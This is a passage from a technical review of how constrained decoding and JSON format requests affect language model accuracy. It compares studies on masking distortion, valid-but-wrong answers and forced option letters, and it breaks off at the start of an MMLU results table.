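The last column shows the result of sampling repeatedly from the unmasked model and keeping only the valid strings. BY is six times as probable as AX, so it makes up 86 per cent of them. With the mask, AX makes up 60 per cent of the output, and masked greedy decoding returns AX every time. At the first step, both A and B can still lead to a valid string, so the mask blocks nothing and the first-step valid share is 1. The mask takes effect only at the second step, when the software has already written A and has to add X.

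In this example, the masked model diverges from the unmasked model by 1.42 nats. The unmasked model produces a complete valid option with probability 0.42, so any method that always returns a valid string must diverge by at least log(1/0.42), or 0.87 nats. The other 0.55 nats come from masking one step at a time. One-token labels avoid this extra divergence because masking and proper conditioning give the same result. The 3.2 nats for the first review come entirely from requiring a label, so step-by-step masking cannot explain a wrong answer there.

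Ye and colleagues built their soccer shoes example on almost the same numbers. Without a mask, "used soccer shoes" is more than five times as probable as "soccer gloves", but with the mask the model returns the gloves 60 per cent of the time. They also prove that, for any amount of probability outside the valid set, some model and list of options produce a distortion at least of the order of log(1/p), where p is the probability inside the valid set. This is a worst case, and the distortion on a particular list may be far smaller. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, point out that the masked result doesn't depend on how improbable the ending is. If the probability of X after A fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, the model would still return AX 60 per cent of the time with the mask.

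*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave that name to the task of sampling only valid text, in proportion to the model's own probabilities. In the paper's main example, Mixtral, an open model, was prompted for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90 per cent of the time without constraints. Park, Wang and colleagues then applied a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings beginning with 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, but after a 0 the mask permits only more zeros, so the output has to be 00000, which does not end in 1 as requested. With the mask, only 30 per cent of the strings ended in 1. The problem does not depend on the prompt. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar with a model that assigns every string the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should then appear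 one time in 17, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

Park and colleagues trace the error to a factor that masking leaves out. To sample correctly, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would end with a valid text. In the AX and BY example, these chances are 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. A mask treats the chance as 1 wherever a valid ending exists. Computing these chances exactly is intractable in general because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Park and colleagues proved that a sampler can estimate them from its own earlier outputs and that, with enough samples, it converges on the correct distribution.

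They then used Mistral-7B to draw 2,000 samples with each method on 36 problems, which involved writing small programs and parsing sentences. On the program problems, the corrected sampler generally came closer to the model's own probabilities than the mask did. On one of them it returned a correct program 1,588 times, compared with 12 for the mask. On another, the mask did better, with 363 correct programs against 69. Park and colleagues report no strong effect on solving the tasks overall. This is plausible because the distortion depends on where the model's valid endings lie and can favour a right answer as well as a wrong one.

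Two other groups compared free text, an ordinary mask and a sampler that corrects the distortion, and found larger effects on quality.

| Task and score | No mask | Mask | Corrected sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing without a given vowel, human rating from 1 to 5 (Melcer and colleagues) | 4.68 | 3.56 | 4.52 |
| Python tasks, share solved at first attempt (Melcer and colleagues) | 21.4% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
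| Document retrieval, average precision score (Ye and colleagues) | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Entity retrieval, relevance score (Ye and colleagues) | 0.340 | 0.600 | 0.735 |

The damage is clearest in the writing task. Melcer and colleagues tested every method on Mistral-7B-Instruct with the same 25 prompts, such as "Provide instructions to tie a tie" without the letter I. Under the mask, the model wrote about a "necktube" and gave lengths in "unches". The software blocked the banned letter only when it was about to appear, when the model was already partway through a phrase that needed it. Corrected sampling could go back and choose other words. Raters scored its texts almost as highly as free text, every one of which contained the banned letter. So the model could write good text without the letter, but the step-by-step mask did not produce it. The sample is small, with 25 texts per method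 and four raters who each scored a quarter of the total.

In the other three rows, the mask beat free text and corrected sampling beat the mask. The Python figures are for the larger of two models and cover only the one-fifth of tasks on which at least one method's output differed. Part of the gap in entity retrieval is probably noise, because Ye and colleagues' own method scored 0.640 instead of 0.600 in a setting where it should perform the same as the ordinary mask. These results support the claim that masking one step at a time loses quality that a better sampler could keep, but they do not suggest that a developer who needs valid output would do better without a mask.

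### Forced tokens as context

In the second mechanism, which does not depend on improbable endings, every token the mask forces becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. If the model was about to write "The answer is" and the software writes an opening brace instead, the model makes all its later predictions from a beginning it would rarely have produced. Reddy and colleagues argue that a run of forced tokens can change the probabilities where the answer goes.

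One example is the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, whose solution is 14. The model had to reply with a JSON object containing a single answer field. The valid share was near zero for the first tokens and never rose above 0.53. At the answer position, "27" had a probability of 0.46, with the rest spread over numbers such as 6, 28 and 84, and the masked output was "27". When the model first wrote a draft without the mask and then answered with it, "14" had a probability close to 1.

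This is one case, and it has a simpler explanation. Dividing 81 by 3 gives 27, so the wrong answer is the result of the first step of the solution. The model may have gone wrong because it had no room for the remaining steps. If so, a plain-text prompt that demanded the number immediately might have produced the same error. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) makes the general point that comparing free generation with a single masked token changes both which tokens the model may use and how much room it has to answer, so the effects of both are attributed to the mask.

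The formula for q(y) cannot explain the 27 either. Every valid reply to the equation starts with the same brace, quotation marks and field name, so the low shares at those steps boost all the possible answers equally. The remaining explanation is the context itself. A model's probabilities depend on the text so far, however it was produced, so the model would have given "27" the same 0.46 if it had written the brace and the field name unforced after the same prompt. The second mechanism is therefore the claim that models answer less well after the openings some formats require, and that a mask forces such an opening when the model would otherwise have chosen a better one.

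### Early experiments on whole tasks

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, drew wide attention to the idea that requiring a format makes models less accurate. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in free text, in a format requested in the prompt, in JSON mode, or in free text that was then converted to the required format. JSON mode guarantees valid JSON, and they assumed it does so by masking. They used nine differently worded prompts per task, and had another model extract the answers so that untidy formatting would not count as an error.

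JSON mode scored worst in most cases on the reasoning tasks, but on classification it was competitive and sometimes best. The gain was particularly large when Gemini 1.5 Flash chose among 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers reduces mistakes in selecting one.

The reasoning results are weaker evidence against masks than they first appear. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field in every JSON-mode reply, so it had to answer before it had worked anything out. Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a full schema, which enforced the fields as well as the syntax. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 94.6 per cent in free text, 87.2 per cent when the prompt only asked for a format and 91.7 per cent under the schema. The schema also scored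 higher than the format request on the other two reasoning tasks, though on one the difference was only 0.3 points. If stricter enforcement always made answers worse, the schema would have scored lower than the format request. The study also drew rebuttals, mainly over its prompts.

Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, ran a broader comparison on eleven open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, five of them base models and six instruction-tuned. Their main task was SQuAD, where the answer is a span of text from a given passage. In one example, the passage describes steam-engine valves and the question asks how engineers provide "lap", an overlap at a port. In free text, the model correctly answered that they lengthen the rubbing surfaces of the valve. Under the mask, it produced valid JSON but copied a later clause about the effect on the exhaust side, which answered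 a different question.

Schall and de Melo chose the best prompt from a pool for each model and decoding method, and every prompt included nine worked examples. They also ran the mask with the prompt written for free text, so only the decoding changed. The figures are the percentage of replies that contained the correct span.

| Model | No mask | Mask, same prompt | Mask, prompt adapted to JSON |
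|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.5 | 37.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 75.1 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek, base | 75.9 | 4.8 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek, instruction-tuned | 68.2 | 53.5 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, base | 75.4 | 12.1 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, instruction-tuned | 67.6 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 64.7 | 4.6 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 81.1 | 70.9 | 73.7 |
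| OLMo 7B, base | 72.0 | 14.8 | 38.0 |
| OLMo 7B, instruction-tuned | 59.4 | 17.4 | 50.6 |
| Phi-3, instruction-tuned | 72.8 | 70.0 | 63.2 |

With the prompt unchanged, all eleven models lost accuracy under the mask, and four of the five base models almost stopped giving correct answers. This is some of the strongest evidence that a mask can do harm on its own. The test was extreme, though, because the nine examples all showed plain-text answers, which the mask then prohibited. Adapting the prompt restored most of the base models' accuracy. That fits the argument about the valid share, since examples in JSON should make JSON more probable before the mask applies. However, Schall and de Melo did not measure the share.

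Schall and de Melo conclude that, with adapted prompts, base models often benefit from masking while instruction-tuned models frequently do worse. Their SQuAD results support the claim about instruction-tuned models well, since all six lost between 2.4 and 11.3 points. The evidence for base models is weaker. Llama gained 17.1 points and Mistral 6.8, but the other three lost between 17 and 34. On a test of instruction-following, two of the five base models gained and all six instruction-tuned models lost. The scoring on SQuAD also somewhat favours free text, because a longer reply has more chances to contain the correct span.

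A comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, measured the probabilities of the answers with and without a JSON opening in front of them. This comes closer to testing the effect of a forced context, because no answer had to be extracted from a free reply. Instruction-tuned Llama fell from 54.4 to 41.0 per cent and Phi-3 from 67.4 to 55.4, while none of the other nine models moved by more than about 4 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, some models did much better after the JSON opening and others much worse. A forced opening can therefore change answers substantially, but it doesn't consistently make them worse.

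To find out why masked answers failed, Schall and de Melo took the SQuAD questions that a model answered correctly in free text but incorrectly under the mask. They compared the probability of the first token of the free answer with that of the first token after the JSON answer delimiter. They report that the probabilities were significantly lower under the mask, and conclude that the mask pushes models away from their natural phrasing and into less confident alternatives. But in the averages they plot, the masked token was more probable for several models. They also give no figures for questions answered correctly under the mask, so one can't tell whether low confidence goes with wrong answers or with JSON in general. And the first token of a free reply may be a routine opening such as "The", whose high probability is weak evidence of confidence in the answer.

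### Separating the mask from the format request

Most of these comparisons change the prompt along with the decoding. Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the two on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, with six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They measured accuracy with a plain prompt, then with a prompt that described the JSON schema, and then with that second prompt and a mask. Describing the schema lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 9.4 to 27.6. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 76.0 per cent to 70.8 and then to 47.6. Lack of room to write out the steps is a less likely explanation here than with the equation, because the schema had a field for them before the field for the answer.

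The comparison is flawed because Reddy and colleagues describe all three figures as answer accuracy, but the masked figures are identical to those in their main results, which counted only replies that were both correct and valid. In a separate run on four of the models, between 2 and 9 per cent of masked replies failed the format check, presumably because they reached the length limit before the closing bracket. Requiring validity could therefore account for several points of the smallest model's loss, but little of the loss in the larger models.

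In the main results, when the prompt asked for JSON, 47.0 per cent of the largest model's replies were both correct and valid without the mask, and 47.6 per cent were with it. In the other five models, the mask changed this figure by between −0.4 and +3.4 points. If the prompts in the two experiments were equivalent, roughly 24 per cent of the largest model's unmasked replies contained a correct answer in an invalid format. The mask made the format valid but did not preserve those answers. A developer whose program can find answers in loosely formatted text would lose many of them by switching to the mask, while one whose program accepts only valid JSON would lose nothing and have far fewer failed calls.

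Reddy and colleagues ran two smaller tests that are relevant to the mechanism. In one, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters thought freely, and the mask applied only to its final answer. Accuracy on MATH500 still fell from 63.2 to 51.2 per cent, which is hard to explain by a lack of room for reasoning. In the other, they tightened the schema for GSM8K so that the answer had to be a whole number instead of any string. If masking itself lowers quality, a tighter schema should do more harm because it permits fewer tokens. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 18.6 in one with 3 billion. The second figure is doubtful because the starting accuracy of 81.58 per cent doesn't match the 73.24 in the main results for the same model. Starting from 73.24, the drop would be about 10 points, which still fits the prediction.

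More recent measurements also attribute most of the accuracy loss to the mask, at least for some models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b, where the measurement was noisy, and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen scored only 27.2 per cent in an early run because its reasoning was cut short, which shows that the effect of a length limit can easily be mistaken for an effect of the mask.

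Llama-3.1-8B lost the most in that test, but it lost the least of the six models in Reddy and colleagues' experiment on MATH500. A model's sensitivity to masking evidently varies with the task and set-up, so one benchmark's result is a poor guide to another's. *Inference for Reasoning Models* advises developers to compare masked and unmasked accuracy on their chosen model before they enforce a schema. Lee and colleagues separated the loss in a similar way with other models and tasks, and found that most of it was present before they applied any mask.

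## The view that the format request, and not the mask, lowers quality

A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and also enforces it with a mask, so a drop in accuracy could come from either. Lee and colleagues argued in April 2026 that most of the drop comes from the request. In their view, a model told to write JSON solves problems less well whether or not software enforces the format, so a better mask could recover only a small part of the loss.

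### Varying the prompt and the mask separately

Lee and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on three sets of reasoning problems. These were MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (500 logic puzzles). Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same prompt and a mask. The three accuracies split the loss into two parts:

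total loss = (free text − request) + (request − request with mask).

A correct answer counted even if the reply broke the format, so the first part is not just a count of parsing failures.

Six models, three tasks and four formats make 72 comparisons. In 39 of them, the request, the mask or both had a statistically significant effect. The effect was already present under the request alone in 36 of the 39, and appeared only under the mask in the other 3. On average, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points and the mask lowered them by another 1.6, which is nearly 30 per cent of the total loss. The difference between the request and the mask looks larger in the counts than in the averages because small effects are harder to detect.

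The clearest evidence that the format request lowers quality comes from a writing test that used no mask. Lee and colleagues had models write essays and other texts in free text and in LaTeX, and another model judged the quality. Qwen3-8B scored 51.5 per cent in free text and 13.7 points less in LaTeX. When the LaTeX commands were removed so that the judge saw only the prose, the model still scored 10.1 points less than in free text.

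Lee and colleagues suggest that a format request shortens or redirects the model's written reasoning. In about 110,000 pairs of replies to the same question, 71 per cent of the structured replies were shorter than the free ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most, and the pattern was almost the same with and without a mask. This is a correlation, and some of the changes are due to chance, because the models sampled one reply per question at a temperature of 1 and two free-text runs would also disagree on some questions.

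The averages also don't show that the mask matters a good deal for JSON on MATH-500, the combination closest to Reddy and colleagues' main experiment. The results for that combination were as follows.

| Model | Free text, % correct | Change with a JSON request | Change with the request and a mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4 | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4 | −4.7 | −3.9 |
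| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5 | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4 | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

The request lowered scores here by an average of 6.6 points across the six models, and the mask lowered them by another 4.3. For three of the models, the mask nearly doubled the loss. With other formats, the mask sometimes helped. Nemotron lost 24.7 points on MATH-500 when the prompt requested LaTeX, but only 4.2 when a mask enforced it.

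*Inference for Reasoning Models* attributes most of the loss to the mask, but its measurements came from GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Requesting JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points on competition problems but raised it by 4.2 on school problems, so the effect of the request depends on the task even for a single model.

### Newer closed models

Lee and colleagues also tested four models available only through their makers' interfaces. The figures below are average changes relative to free text across the three reasoning tasks.

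| Model | Format request | Request and mask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

On average, the format request did not lower the three newer models' performance, which shows that such a request doesn't have to make a model reason worse. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether this comes from training on structured output, from other training or from scale. Four models from three companies are also too few to establish a trend.

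GPT-5.4 nano's fall of 15.9 points is the most serious exception to Lee and colleagues' thesis, because it appeared only when they added the mask. JSON was unaffected, but with XML on MATH-500, accuracy fell from about 86 per cent with the format request alone to 29.5 per cent with the mask. The masked replies were less than half as long, and the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think the model's training for structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 per cent with the same prompt and mask.

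Sampling with a mask never makes a permitted reply less likely. So if the service only masked tokens, at most about 30 per cent of the unmasked replies can have been both correct and allowed by the grammar, and more than half must have been correct but not allowed by it. This is possible, since the XML grammar prohibits < and > inside the reasoning, where a maths solution may well need them. The other possible explanation for such a large fall is that the service changes something else as well as applying the mask.

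### Matched prompts

An earlier dispute was also about the wording of prompts. In November 2024 the company .txt, also known as dottxt, published *Say What You Mean*, Kurt's reply to a study by Tam and colleagues that reported that format restrictions harm reasoning. The company sells constrained decoding software, so it has a commercial interest in the question, but it published its code, and others could check the main objection. Kurt pointed out that the free-text and JSON runs had used different prompts. One prompt for the JSON runs told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields.

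Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with and without a mask, using the same prompt. On the task of joining the last letters of four names, the model scored 73 per cent when the prompt requested JSON and 77 per cent when a mask also enforced it. Scores on the other two tasks rose by 1 and 3 points with the mask. The letters task has only 150 questions, so its 4-point gain amounts to six questions. Its mask also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which gave some information about the right answer as well as the format.

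In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) reproduced the Llama results and then tested GPT-4o mini. On a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, the model scored 95.1 per cent in free text and 89.8 per cent under a JSON schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, the scores were 92.7 and 65.9 per cent. The free-text prompt did not ask for JSON, so this comparison changes both the request and the mask. Castillo also requested JSON through function calling, which he distinguishes from constrained decoding, and the model scored 79.7 per cent without the examples and 69.5 per cent with them. The loss is real, but the request explains it at least as well as the mask does.

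In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran the broadest matched comparison, using eleven open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten of the models solved problems, and the eleventh only extracted answers. They separated three kinds of constraint that earlier work had often treated as one. A format constraint enforces only the structure, such as a JSON object whose answer field may hold any text. A validity constraint also limits the answer, such as to one of four letters or a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint fixes part of the reasoning, such as an opening "Let's think step by step".

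The figures below are percentages of correct answers on the last-letters task. In "JSON throughout", the model writes its reasoning in a field of the JSON object. In "reasoning first", the model reasons in plain text and the mask applies only to the JSON answer at the end.

| Model and output style | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning first | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
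| Qwen3-8B, JSON throughout | 75.6 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, JSON throughout | 23.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, JSON throughout | 0 | 35.8 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, JSON throughout | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The first row contains the gain of 17.4 points that Nguyen and colleagues highlight. All of it came from telling the software that the answer has four letters, and none from the format constraint. In one example, the model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the validity constraint, it could not stop after three letters, so it wrote "oyaa". This correction is useful and easy to apply, but only when the developer knows something about the answer in advance.

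Most of the larger gains, such as Qwen3.5-9B's, come from replies that the scoring program could not read. Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K rose from 0 to 86.7 per cent because only 0.2 per cent of its unmasked replies parsed. Nguyen and colleagues describe two common causes. Some replies explained the solution before giving the JSON, and others wrapped the JSON in a Markdown code fence, which many programs would remove. They counted both as wrong because the prompt had not asked for either. They argue that if developers want to accept fenced JSON, the mask has to permit it too.

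The JSON runs could not have shown that the mask does harm, because they used greedy decoding and this scoring counts invalid replies as wrong. If the unmasked reply is valid, the mask allows the most probable token at every step, so masked greedy decoding produces the same reply. If the unmasked reply is invalid, it already counts as wrong. The mask can therefore raise the score but never lower it, even if it harms the reasoning. The experiments show how much a mask improves results under strict scoring, but not how many correct, badly formatted answers the mask replaced with wrong ones.

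The comparison between output styles is more informative. With both constraints active, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0 per cent when it reasoned inside JSON and 71.0 per cent when it reasoned first. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such gaps to the prompt, but here too the mask changes along with the prompt. It covers the whole reply when the model reasons inside JSON and only the last few words when it reasons first. Scoring Llama's unmasked JSON replies leniently would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the mask.

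### The proof and its conditions

Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that a suitable mask cannot lower accuracy. It applies the earlier formula for q(y) to the correct answer Y*, given a prompt x and a fixed piece of reasoning R. If Z₁ to Z_T are the valid shares at each step, the probability of Y* with the mask is

P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

The result is at least P(Y* | x, R), the probability without the mask, and is strictly greater if the mask blocks any token with positive probability at any step in generating Y*.

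The mathematics is correct, and it depends on three conditions. The reasoning must be the same with and without the mask, an answer that the program can't parse must count as wrong, and the mask must permit the correct answer.

The earlier example with two valid strings, AX and BY, meets all three if BY is the correct answer.

| Outcome | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| BY, valid and correct | 0.36 | 0.40 |
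| AX, valid but wrong | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Invalid | 0.58 | 0 |

As the proof implies, the chance of a right answer rises from 0.36 to 0.40, but the chance of a valid but wrong answer rises tenfold. This is consistent with the proof, because the same steps apply to any permitted answer, and with AX in place of Y* they show that the mask cannot make AX less likely either. Among the answers that pass the format check, the proportion that are correct falls from 86 to 40 per cent.

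Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1, an invalid one 0, and a valid but wrong one −c, the average value is 0.36 − 0.06c without the mask and 0.40 − 0.60c with it. The mask gives the higher average only if c is below about 0.07, so that a wrong answer does less than a thirteenth as much harm as a correct one does good. That may be true of a rough tag on a product review but is unlikely to be true of a payment.

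The condition about parsing explains much of the disagreement with Reddy and colleagues. Suppose half of the invalid texts in the example contain the right answer in some other form. Without the mask, a person would then find the right answer in 65 per cent of replies, and a strict program would find it in 36 per cent. With the mask, both would find it in 40 per cent. The mask lowers accuracy as judged by a person but raises it as judged by a strict program, so both views can be right, each about a different measure of accuracy. The two measures can differ widely in practice. When Kurt rescored one set of free-text replies that Tam and colleagues had saved, a strict pattern found 35 per cent correct and a looser pattern found 61 per cent.

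The condition about fixed reasoning does not hold when the mask restricts the reasoning as well as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing can be proved in general about such cases. Forcing replies to open with "Let's think step by step" lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a 2026 mathematics competition from 62.2 to 55.6 per cent, though it raised the scores of three other models by 1 to 2.4 points. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a related fault called "premature triggering" in a system where certain tokens switch the mask on. If one of these tokens appears too soon, the mask can cut off the reasoning.

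The last condition fails when the list leaves out the right answer, as when a label set has no entry for a question about opening hours. The mask then makes a correct answer impossible.

### More valid but wrong answers

The increase in valid but wrong answers also appears in measurements, most clearly in small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared a prompt that requested JSON with a mask that enforced a schema containing only an answer. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each attempted 1,000 problems of five kinds. The mask raised the proportion of valid replies from 61.5 to 100 per cent, and the proportion of all replies that were valid but wrong from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent.

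Accuracy fell from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent when Ray counted a right answer in any format, but only from 12.0 to 11.0 per cent when the reply also had to be usable by a program. The results for three problem types show why the scoring matters so much. The last two columns give the difference between the valid replies and the correct ones.

| Problem type | Correct in any format, no mask | Correct and usable, no mask | Correct, with mask | Valid but wrong, no mask | Valid but wrong, with mask |
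|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 29.7% | 94.7% |
| True-or-false logic | 36.8% | 27.2% | 33.3% | 6.1% | 66.7% |
| Tracking objects | 29.0% | 29.0% | 16.5% | 69.7% | 83.5% |

In arithmetic, the mask lowered the score by 27 points under the lenient measure and raised it by 2 under the strict one, so someone could cite the same replies in support of either view. Without the mask, most of the correct answers were in malformed objects, which a program would have rejected. With the mask, the program almost always receives a well-formed number, but the number is nearly always wrong.

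Object tracking does not fit this explanation, because nearly all the replies were valid without the mask and the mask still lowered accuracy by 12.5 points. Ray's most striking result does not fit it either. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request for a meeting into a calendar entry. All 200 replies were valid with or without the mask, but the mask lowered the proportion of correct entries from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent. Almost all the new errors were in the duration field. In one, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry for 180 minutes.

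A mask alone cannot cause such a fall if the prompt is the same and the mask permits every entry the checker accepts, since each correct entry would be at least as likely as before. At least one of those conditions must therefore have failed. Ray's printed prompt template does not list the required fields, yet every unmasked reply contained them, so the unmasked runs may have used a fuller prompt. The mask may also have blocked entries that the checker accepts. Some engines, for example, require the fields in a fixed order, while a JSON validator accepts any order. Ray found that one model's accuracy changed when a different engine enforced the same schema, which suggests that such details matter. The loss matters to a developer whatever its cause, but it is weak evidence about masking in general.

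The mask helped SmolLM2, the largest of the three models in Ray's tests. It became more accurate under the schema because it followed the format poorly without one. Ray separately tested Qwen2.5-3B to see whether the loss disappears in a somewhat larger model, but its accuracy fell from 39.0 to 23.7 per cent.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports much better results from masks on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Without masks, between 79 and 100 per cent of each model's output was valid; with them, all of it was. Content scores rose too, from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama under one engine. Eleven of Chavan's 14 tasks involve writing JSON to match a description, filling in a given schema or extracting details from a text such as a receipt, so the models probably had less to work out than in Ray's problems.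 Some of the gain also came from correcting type errors. Two models had written a price as the text "4.98" where the schema required a number, and the mask eliminated this error.

The mask did not supply content that the model failed to produce. One task required a web search followed by an email. Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, both with and without the mask, and the schema accepted this because it required at least one action. The small Llama model requested both actions under the mask and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan calls this a "hollow rescue". The study ran only 14 tasks, once each, so it can show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

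Larger models show the same change on a smaller scale. In function-calling tests reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a schema raised Qwen3-8B's valid calls from 84.5 to 100 per cent and its correct calls from 52.0 to 57.5 per cent, so valid but wrong calls rose from 32.5 to 42.5 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B produced only valid calls even without the schema, and adding it did not change their accuracy.

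Lee and colleagues do not report valid but wrong answers separately, but their averages put bounds on the rate. With the mask, 92.2 per cent of replies were valid and 55.7 per cent were correct, so at least 36.5 per cent were valid but wrong. Without it, 55.7 per cent were valid and 57.3 per cent were correct. If validity and correctness were unrelated, the rate would have risen from about 24 per cent without the mask to 41 per cent with it, while accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. A study that measures only accuracy can therefore show little effect from the mask even when a downstream program is accepting far more wrong answers.

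### A mask without a format request

Lee and colleagues tested three of the four possible combinations of format request and mask. They left out the mask without a format request because it produced incoherent text. Leaving it out was reasonable for a study of how people normally use structured output, but the omitted combination is the clearest case of software forcing a model to write text it would not otherwise write.

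Because of this omission, the average of 1.6 points measures only the loss from adding a mask to a prompt that already requests the format. The request raises the valid share, so the models were already more inclined to produce the format when the mask was applied. If Lee and colleagues had added the mask first and the request second, the mask would presumably have caused a large loss, and the request would then have recovered much of it. Most of Schall and de Melo's base models followed this pattern. Their accuracy collapsed under a JSON mask, and much of it returned once the prompt matched the mask. The effect of each factor depends on the other, so no single division of the loss between them holds in every setting.

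A mask for a JSON schema also delivers part of the format request, because it forces the model to write the field names, which then become part of the text it continues. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* treats the wording of these names as a form of instruction. For example, a model may work through a solution in a field called "reasoning" but give only a result in one called "answer".

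Bare labels avoid this complication. Nguyen and colleagues ran a small test with them on film reviews, using a prompt that asked for exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words changed almost nothing, as expected if the models were already going to write one of them. A second mask blocked both words and allowed ten others, including "Good", "Impressive", "Bad" and "Critical".

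| Model | No mask, % correct | Change when the mask permits the requested labels | Change when the mask permits only other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6 | 0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6 | 0 | −9.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6 | 0 | −8.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6 | +0.2 | −8.8 |

Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points when the mask contradicted the prompt, and two of the models made more than twice as many errors. All of those errors were permitted words, so a format check would have accepted them. Most of the forced words still matched the reviews, which suggests that a model can often express the same judgement in words it was not going to use. But every review had a correct label and the models were ready to give one, so the test does not cover a model that was going to decline or answer a different question.

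## The view that a forced choice is not the model's own answer

A forced answer can be correct and still misrepresent how the model would have responded. Suppose a model would answer a question about taxes by setting out both sides, but a mask makes it choose "agree". The researcher then records an opinion that the model would not have expressed. An exam's answer key at least shows whether a forced answer was correct, but questions about a model's opinions, values or willingness to answer have no key, so the forced answers alone don't reveal the problem. Researchers who hold this view therefore compare the forced choice with what the same model writes freely.

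### Option letters and written answers

Wang and colleagues tested the common practice of taking the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. They used six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral. The models answered the MMLU exam and 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, with the options for each survey question in ten orders.

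The prompts for the survey questions had four levels of instruction. The loosest asked the model to select one option, the next asked for only a single letter, and the strictest told it to start its reply with a single letter. The fourth showed an example that ended in "Answer: C". Searching the replies for an option letter correctly identified the model's choice only 55 per cent of the time, so Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a classifier, which was 99 per cent accurate.

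The most probable letter disagreed with the written answer on 66.2 per cent of the survey questions for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. The smallest model refused 51.4 per cent of the questions. If its two figures come from the same instruction, refusals explain at most 51.4 points of the disagreement, and at least about 15 points had another cause. Refusals may explain less than that, because "Refused" was one of the lettered options and a written refusal could therefore match the most probable letter.

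Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in five of the six models but did not eliminate it. The example ending in "Answer: C" made it worse in most of them. With that example, the largest Llama 2 model's top letter was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so the top letter was partly copied from the example.

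On MMLU, the results were as follows.

| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
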